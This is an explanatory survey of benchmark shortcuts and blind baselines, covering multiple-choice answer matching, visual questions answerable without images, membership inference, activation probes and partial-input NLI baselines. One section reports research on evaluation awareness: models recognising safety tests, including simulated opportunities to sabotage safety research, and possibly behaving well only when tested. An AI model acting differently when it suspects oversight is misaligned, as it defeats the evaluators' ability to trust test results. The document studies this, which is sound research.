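Several of these benchmarks are revisions meant to be better or harder. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. This made guessing much harder, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, presumably because machine-written options are easy to recognise. The revised TruthfulQA has only one wrong option per question, to prevent the odd-one-out trick, but the classifier could still tell it from the right one in most cases. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag with fewer flawed items. Its makers found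 that prompted models without the question did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better.

Training can reveal patterns that prompting misses. On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen model scored 23 percent when prompted with only the options and 41 percent after training. As with other retrained probes, the scores reflect patterns in the data, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model need not use these patterns when it can read the question.

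### Free answers matched to a reference

Chandak and colleagues argue that the multiple-choice format itself is at fault, because it tests whether a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, while users want the model to produce the right answer. They propose answer matching, in which the tested model answers the question in its own words without seeing any options. A second model receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference.

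One study compared scoring methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program checked whether each of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers was correct. The researchers then measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which has the same scale as Cohen's κ.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model finds most probable after the question | 0.07 |
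| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately, with all verdicts required to be right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching answers to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching answers to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85 percent of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer without seeing the options. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, and in others the options may have helped the model notice and correct a mistake.

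They also tested answers in ordinary language, using MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models and people both graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and the models agreed with a human grader about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. This shows that models can do the comparison as well as people, but not that the reference answers are right.

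When the format changed from multiple choice to free answers, several open models ranked lower and some proprietary chat models ranked higher. Accuracy on the selected GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored about 60 percent, so models still had room to improve on a benchmark that had looked nearly solved. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

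Answer matching needs questions with one clear answer. Many multiple-choice questions do not have one until the reader sees the options, and leaving these out removed more than half of the items and left a higher proportion of science and engineering questions. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarisation, which have many good answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check.

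### Knowledge or patterns in visual benchmarks

Hiding the options doesn't help when the question gives the answer away, as often happens in benchmarks about images and videos. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer such questions without the image or video. It can use knowledge from its general training, such as roughly how tall a refrigerator is, or it can learn patterns in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Some questions in CV-Bench, which uses still images, ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

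Their test-set stress test measures these two sources separately with a text-only model, Qwen2-7B:

1. Record the untrained model's score on the questions and options, without images. This reflects what it already knows.
2. Divide the test set at random into five parts.
3. Train the model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test. Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it.
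5. Subtract the untrained score from the average trained score. The difference reflects what the model learned from the other questions.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, the score includes partial credit for close estimates. GPT-4o's figures in the last column are ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

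| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen2-7B | Trained on the other parts | Gain (points) | GPT-4o without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

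Training on the text of the questions helped most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, where many questions come from templates. It barely helped Qwen on MMMU, which contains university-level questions with images. Yet GPT-4o answered more than half of the MMMU questions correctly without the images, even though the researchers counted its refusals as wrong. It probably already knew enough about the subjects.

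Testing a model without visual input can fail to show that one benchmark is easier to answer blind than another, unless the model is trained first. Before training, Qwen scored about 25 percent blind on both MMStar, whose makers chose questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

Knowledge and patterns in the test set are not perfectly separated. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres on their longest side and hardly vary. If a probe learns this from other questions, its higher score is attributed to a pattern in the test set, but a larger model may already know how big dishwashers are. The gain therefore depends partly on what the probe knew beforehand. Part of the gain on CV-Bench could also have come from learning to answer with a letter, so the researchers gave the untrained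 model credit for guessing when it didn't answer with one. Without that credit, the gain would have been 18.4 points. On MMMU, accuracy rose by 5.4 points while the average probability of the correct option fell slightly, so the result also depends on which measure is used.

A model can learn these patterns without being trained on the test set. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions generated with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who reported only the score with videos could easily mistake this gain for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

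### Removing the questions a probe can answer

The stress test also scores each question, so designers can remove the ones that are easiest to answer without the image. Brown and colleagues did this in batches, rescoring the remaining questions after each batch, a procedure adapted from adversarial filtering. They also tried hand-written filters for each type of question, such as one that removed questions about objects of typical size.

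Pruning is almost certain to lower the blind score, because it removes questions that blind models tend to get right. A more useful measure is the gap between a model's scores with and without vision after pruning, compared with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random. In the table, the VSI-Bench rows are for LLaVA-Video-7B after the extra training, and the MMMU row is for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

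| Benchmark and method | Questions removed | Gap before (points) | Gap after pruning | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, hand-written filters | 54% | 12.4 | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench, automatic within each question type | 54% | 12.4 | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench, automatic within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| MMMU, automatic | 11% | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

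Pruning clearly beat random removal only when it removed more than half of VSI-Bench and was done within each question type. On MMMU, 1,000 random removals gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so a gap of 7.5 is unremarkable. This would be expected if MMMU has few patterns to remove, but the test is weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench. The hand-written filters widened the gap by more than one point for only three of seven models.

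Pruning also changes what a benchmark covers. The hand-written filters removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones. Different probes also select different questions for removal. In one comparison, the language model and a simpler classifier based on hand-picked features selected 1,132 questions between them, but only 68 were selected by both. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test after pruning, so the pruned benchmark may contain new patterns.

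### Blind scores of newer models

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models from 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell them anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. This ratio makes the benchmarks look worse than they are because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70 percent with the image and guesses without it would score about 50 percent, which is 71 percent of its original accuracy.

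The share recovered avoids this problem by subtracting the guessing score from both figures. The table shows this share for three models and three benchmarks, calculated from the published counts. Guessing scores 25 percent on this version of MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20 percent on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), which have five.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Share recovered |
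|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 57% |
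| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 25% |

Without the images, all three models did much better than guessing, but the images still raised their scores a great deal. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's accuracy without the images was higher than its gain from them. By their own counts, this is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks, where it gained 39.9 points (MedXpertQA-MM) and 36.7 points (MicroVQA). Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks.

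The wording of a blind test also affects the result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the model uses hidden cues only when it proceeds as if it had an image. It may also reason less carefully when told to guess. In either case, a blind test that asks for guesses can underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

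In the same study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The comparison favours the text-only model because it was trained on more than 500,000 questions from the same source. The result is still strong evidence that a model can score well on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

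Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the image, about three quarters of each benchmark. Much of this could be luck, because at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49 percent of five-option questions and 58 percent of four-option ones. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, which is worse than guessing. The filter kept questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, and perhaps some with wrong labels, so the remaining set is not a fair sample of questions that need the image.

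How much the image matters also varies greatly by domain. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on questions from ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents. At least one model was right without the image on 46.1 percent of the questions, a figure that again includes lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one domain and by 77.3 in another.

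Some models choose an answer even when they can decline. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) replaced the images with plain grey ones and added the option "cannot determine", but multimodal reasoning models still chose other options. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On MMStar, this cut one measure of unsupported answers from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within a point of the original. The trained model would score very low in a blind test, even though MMStar's questions had not changed.

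A low score without the image can mean that the questions need the image or only that the model declined to guess. Benchmark designers now often test models with the image or the question removed before release. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does both for a Polish visual benchmark, in separate tests. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models answered 40 to 69 percent of its basic questions with the image and only 5 to 9 percent without it, and concludes that the text alone is not enough to answer them. Training a text-only model on some of the questions and testing it on the rest would check that conclusion more directly.

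## Do detectors of hidden properties beat a word count?

Some detectors are meant to identify a property that nobody can see in the text itself, such as whether a model trained on that text or whether a model recognises a test. Researchers check these detectors on examples with and without the property. If the two groups also differ in topic, date or formatting, a classifier that only counts words can separate them. This classifier serves as the handicapped model because it receives the text but has no access to the model under study. If it scores as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that the detector measures anything hidden.

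### Was this text in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model trained on a given text. Researchers call the training texts members and all others non-members. The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts each word, since models are usually better at predicting text they trained on. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions in training data.

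A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Developers rarely publish such a split, so many researchers collect the texts afterwards, taking members from likely training sources and non-members from material published after the training data ends. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, using simple attacks that never use the model. The table shows three of these datasets. A false positive is a non-member that an attack labels as a member.

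| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after 2022 | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |

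For WikiMIA, Das and colleagues first tried a rule that extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if the latest is before 2023. It found 52.3 percent of the members, more than the best attack did. A bag-of-words classifier reached 94.7 percent. The preprint dataset was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description. There, they predicted "member" if a paper cited only work from before 2022, which produced no false positives.

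The BookMIA result is less clear-cut, because the word count's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the published attack's, when no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Part of its success had come from words specific to an author or book, such as characters' names. The dataset is still unsuitable for measuring what a model has memorised, because the word count reaches 0.803 without any access to the model.

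The word count's higher score shows that these datasets cannot distinguish an attack that detects whether a text was in the training data from one that detects the text's date. It does not prove that the published attacks relied on dates. Nor does it make the word count a better attack, since the word count learned from labelled examples in the benchmark and would fail on members and non-members from the same period.

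Meeus, Shilov and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK* (2024). Their word counter had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years. They also examined old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The dataset's makers had balanced the books' original publication years across the groups, but the word counter still separated the groups almost perfectly because the library's standard notices had changed. Cutting the first and last tenth of each book lowered the AUC only to 0.89. Books the library released later contained fewer old spellings and offensive terms.

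In December 2025, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova extended the test to images in *FiMMIA*. They trained simple classifiers on properties such as texture, without using the model under attack. On a set of Flickr photographs, this blind approach reached an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.942 for the best published attack. On a set involving images generated by DALL-E, the figures were 0.999 and 0.840. They released similar tools for audio and video, but knew of no common benchmarks in those formats to test.

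On one image dataset, LAION-MI, the blind image classifier found only 1.11 percent of members at 1 percent false positives, about what guessing would give. But Das and colleagues had found 8.9 percent of LAION-MI's members from the captions alone. A blind baseline therefore has to cover every part of the input, because members and non-members may be well matched in one part but differ in another.

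### What happens when the texts match?

A random split removes these cues. On random samples from the Pile, a public training set, Meeus and colleagues' word counter had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Filtering the data after the split can reintroduce the cues. When other researchers removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, the remaining non-members were unusual texts, and the AUC rose as high as 0.86 for computer code.

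*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models whose developers published the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, the texts it had already been trained on are members and those scheduled for later are non-members. The developers had shuffled the texts, so the two groups should not differ systematically.

Four blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on this split of the Pile. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. Much of the attacks' earlier success therefore probably came from the datasets. Models can still reveal information about their training data. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on pretraining data by training many reference models for comparison, which takes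 much more computation.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides two versions of a benchmark, one matched on text quality, date and vocabulary and one deliberately mismatched. Comparing an attack's scores on the two shows how much the mismatch raises them.

Detectors of machine-written text need a narrower baseline than a word count. They can legitimately use vocabulary, because the evidence that a machine wrote something has to be in the text, whereas membership in a training set depends on a model's history. Formatting is a more doubtful cue, because copying and pasting can change it. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports that the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes alone gave AUCs of 0.943 to 0.997 on three collections of scientific papers.

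### Random labels and text-only baselines

Activation classifiers, which read a property from a model's internal states, raise a further doubt. A classifier with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model has already worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. For a classifier that labels parts of speech, it works as follows:

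1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs.
2. Relabel the training and test texts accordingly.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on these labels, using the same internal states.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the classifier can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. If it learns them well, its accuracy on the real labels may also come from memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 94.3 percent on real parts of speech and 74.5 percent on random ones, a selectivity of only 19.8 points. However, a different test in the same study had ranked that method as the most selective.

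Critics also question whether the control resembles the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which is not enough to identify real parts of speech.

A text-only baseline can reveal a confound in the dataset that a control task misses. The control task trains a classifier on the same internal states but with random labels. The baseline uses the real labels and replaces the internal states with the text. Suppose that every test prompt is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message. A classifier trained on the internal states with random labels would score 50 percent on new prompts. With the real labels, it could score 100 percent by detecting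 the answer options. Its selectivity would then be as high as possible, even though it was detecting only the format. A word count would also score 100 percent, which would reveal the problem.

Researchers can design a control task around a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), classifiers predict whether inserting a saved internal state from a chain of reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising a state's position. To keep that shortcut available in the control, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real classifiers still beat those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. This method requires knowing the shortcut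 in advance, while a word count can pick up cues that nobody has listed.

### Misleading wording

In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states just before it answers show what a request requires. They compared activation classifiers, which use these states, with baselines that use only the text. Each request had three yes-or-no labels, for whether it needs outside information, needs processing such as arithmetic, and changes something, as a booking does. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. All the classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 requests.

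| What the classifier received | Main test, 920 requests (%) | Misleading wording, 220 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| The same, plus short runs of letters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embedding from a separate language model | 84.1 | 37.3 |

On the main test, the wording of a request usually suggests the correct label. A classifier that relies on wording and one that relies on meaning will therefore give most requests the same label, and either could score 94 percent. The second test distinguishes between them. In one of its requests, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that live data is needed, but the answer is already in the request.

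The activation classifier's lead over the word count grew from 11 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading requests. Choo and colleagues finalized the misleading requests before testing, so they did not choose them because the word count missed them. But the activation classifier lost about a third of its accuracy on these requests, which suggests that it also relied partly on wording.

The results also varied by label. On requests designed to mislead about processing, the word count was right 44.3 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the activation classifier was right 67.1 percent of the time. On requests designed to mislead about whether something changes, the word count was right 79.5 percent of the time and the classifier 97.3 percent. The study's rules base this second label on the explicit verbs in the request, so predicting it from the words is legitimate.

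Everything the internal states contain about a request is computed from the text. The lead therefore means only that a simple classifier finds more usable information in those states than in word counts, and a stronger text-only model might close the gap. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

### Does a model know that it is being tested?

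Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model that recognises safety tests could behave well only during them. Researchers usually study this ability by comparing benchmark prompts with real conversations, but the two also differ in topic and format. Four studies from 2026 deal with this problem in different ways, but none reports a word-count baseline in its main text.

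In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose. One classifier was trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to separate benchmark questions from chats of similar length. A second was also trained on chats rewritten as benchmark questions and on opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each classifier labeled as evaluation.

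| Prompts | Trained on two groups (%) | Trained on four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chats | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Requests from safety benchmarks | 0 | 0 |

The first classifier detected the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly found that most of the internal features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt in a small Gemma model corresponded to formatting.

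Devbunova concludes that the second classifier learned the underlying concept, but the evidence is weak. The opening line of a dialogue contains little that would mark it as a test, so a score of 100 percent suggests that the classifier recognised the source. It also labelled none of the 920 safety-benchmark requests as evaluation, although all of them come from tests. A word-count classifier trained on the same four groups would show how well vocabulary alone distinguishes them.

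Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) controlled the training prompts more tightly in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator, and took the average difference in internal states as a measure of evaluation awareness. In each of six models, this measure separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

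The test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the matched pairs make a surface explanation unlikely, and they found that random directions in the internal states separated the prompts less well. That comparison, which resembles a control task, shows that the measure picks up something specific, but it does not show whether that is evaluation awareness or something else, such as formality.

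Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, instead asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test, and obtained AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89. Using cues in the text is legitimate here, since the question is whether a model can recognise a test by any means. A word count would still show how easy these tests are to recognise. In a separate experiment with only real-use transcripts, one irrelevant factor, the model that wrote the transcript, explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use.

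### Separating the task from the environment

A model may recognise a test because the task is unusual or because the simulated users and tools seem fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took logs of their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute using Claude Code, a programming assistant. A language model summarised the task in each log, and the researchers ran the same tasks in their simulated environment.

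Models saw one real log and one simulated run and had to say which was the test. When both contained ordinary tasks, only the environment should have distinguished them. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. When the simulated runs instead included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models recognised them much more easily. Since the environment alone had been hard to detect, most of this difference probably came from the task. The models' explanations also often mentioned the high stakes.

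The real and simulated transcripts may be distinguishable despite the models' near-chance accuracy. The models answered from a prompt, and a classifier trained on labelled transcripts might find differences they missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judging model produced its own simulated ones, so differences in writing style could have helped some judges and misled others. This may be why several scored below 50 percent.

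Souly and colleagues think models will unavoidably recognise the task to some extent, because they probably do not yet face such high-stakes situations in real use. If a real opportunity for sabotage would seem just as suspicious to a model, its behaviour in the simulation could still be representative. A fake-looking environment is a more serious flaw, because models would not encounter one in real use.

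## What do a high score and a low score prove?

When a hypothesis-only classifier scores 70 percent on SNLI, people may draw any of these conclusions:

- The data allow a shortcut, because the hypotheses alone predict many of the labels.
- A model trained on the full data takes the shortcut and neglects the premise.
- The model can't do the task properly, so it would fail wherever the shortcut is unavailable.

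The score supports only the claim about the data, since the full-input model is a different model. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate this with a human learner. Someone learning the task with the premises hidden must rely on give-away words, but the same person may learn to compare the two sentences when the premises are visible, even though the give-away words are still there.

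### Editing the premise so that the label changes

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a full-input model had learned to use the premise by rewriting premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One SNLI premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts it. In the edited premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis now follows. A model that judges by the hypothesis alone gives the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

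They made 600 such items. Half came from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. The rest came from a dataset in which a model reads a premise, a hypothesis and an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more likely (a strengthener) or less likely (a weakener). In these, they edited the hypothesis and kept the update. They used only items that a handicapped model had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain artifacts. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.78 on the SNLI items and 0.76 on the others.

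The table shows how a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data scored on the edited items.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

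RoBERTa averaged 73 percent over the six SNLI rows. A model that ignored the premise would have failed nearly every item it had previously got right, so RoBERTa used the premise. But it scored 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test set, and artifacts may explain part of the difference. On some items with updates, the model stayed highly confident in the old label, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to artifacts strong enough to override the context.

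The 42 percent may have a similar cause. A model that has learned to associate added motives and details with "neutral" may keep answering "neutral" even when the new premise states them. With only 50 items, the 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 56 percent, but even 56 percent is well below the figures in the other rows.

A bag-of-words classifier that received the full input scored 16 percent on the edited SNLI items and 24.3 percent on the others, while guessing would score about 33 and 50 percent. These scores overstate how hard the items are. The researchers chose many of them because this same classifier got the original versions right, and the edits changed the correct answers, so the classifier was wrong whenever it repeated an answer that had been right. Still, the low scores suggest that the edits didn't add any obvious new words that give away the answer.

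Srikanth and Rudinger point out that using the context is necessary for inference but not sufficient. For example, a model that only counts the words shared by the premise and hypothesis uses both sentences without inferring anything from them.

A model can use the premise and still rely on single words. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) gave trained models one word at a time, with the rest of the input empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data with the 50 least associated. A model trained on SNLI gave the label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the most associated words than for the least associated. On RTE, which has about a hundredth as many examples, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs differ from the models' usual inputs, so the size of the effect in normal sentences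 is uncertain. Reliance on a shortcut is a matter of degree and can differ from item to item.

### Is every predictive word an artifact?

A high score also leaves open whether the predictive feature is a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues take a strict view. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/K

Here xᵢ is a simple feature, such as the presence of one word, y is any label and K is the number of labels. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so a test of understanding shouldn't reward any word by itself. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually favourable, but a competent reader knows that the word can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use "amazing", but they object to treating its accuracy as evidence of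 understanding.

Data written or selected by people will rarely meet this standard. Suppose favourable and unfavourable sentences with "amazing" would be equally common, but writers discard an unfavourable one with probability r. For every favourable sentence, 1 − r unfavourable ones remain, so

p(favourable | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 55.6 percent. In a dataset with 100 such sentences, this is only 1.1 standard errors above 50 percent and could easily be chance. With 10,000 sentences, it is 11 standard errors above. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance but does make it easier for a model to learn. Gardner and colleagues ran a significance test on all 28,000 words in SNLI and found many more associations than earlier studies had listed. The words most strongly associated with the neutral label were "for" and "to", which don't look like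 give-away words.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied that a word can predict a label without affecting it, or affect it without predicting it. The argument uses a toy language of restaurant reviews, such as "The pizza is delicious." If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a favourable review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change whether it is favourable. Now suppose half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation. Then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts anything by itself, although changing either one reverses the meaning.

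In realistic reviews, "pizza" and "delicious" would both predict the label, and both would break the rule that Gardner and colleagues propose. Eisenstein considers the link with "pizza" more harmful because it would disappear or reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi, while "delicious" keeps its meaning everywhere. Even this tiny language satisfies the rule only when several frequencies balance exactly, and a larger grammar needs more such coincidences. Researchers therefore need to understand the task to decide which correlations matter. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label even though changing them should not change it.

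Negation in SNLI doesn't fit that description, since adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) puts such features in a separate class. A model should use these features, and its answer should change when they change. It goes wrong when it treats the word as decisive without checking the premise.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words wouldn't be enough anyway. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

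| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it would then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". If the pairs were balanced too, a model could still memorise longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

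Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. Readers often lack context and need sensible defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. A model would not learn these defaults from a dataset that lacked them. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which models should not use as defaults. When a text is truly ambiguous, they would rather the model decline to answer or ask for more information.

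These arguments suggest checking a high probe score by changing only the predictive feature and asking people whether the label should change. The label should not change if the feature is the word "pizza", but it often should if the feature is the word "not". If the feature is the length of a chatbot's answer, whether the label should change depends on the request.

Edited data need care because editing can also create artifacts. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, edits remove single-word associations if they change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43 percent of the time for the median word, and hardly any word predicted the answer afterwards. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the associations were about as strong as before. When there are only two labels and every edit reverses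 them, a word that the editor leaves in place predicts the opposite label after the edit. This does little harm in a test set like the 600 items above, but a model trained only on such edits could learn the reversed cues.

### A shortcut that neither half contains

A low score is also easy to misread, because a shortcut may need both parts of the input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues built a dataset to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

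| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

In the most extreme version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset. Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model that sees only the premise's word, or only the hypothesis's word, can't do better than 33 percent accuracy, even with a larger probe or more training data. A model that sees both words can reach 100 percent with a nine-entry lookup table and no knowledge of language.

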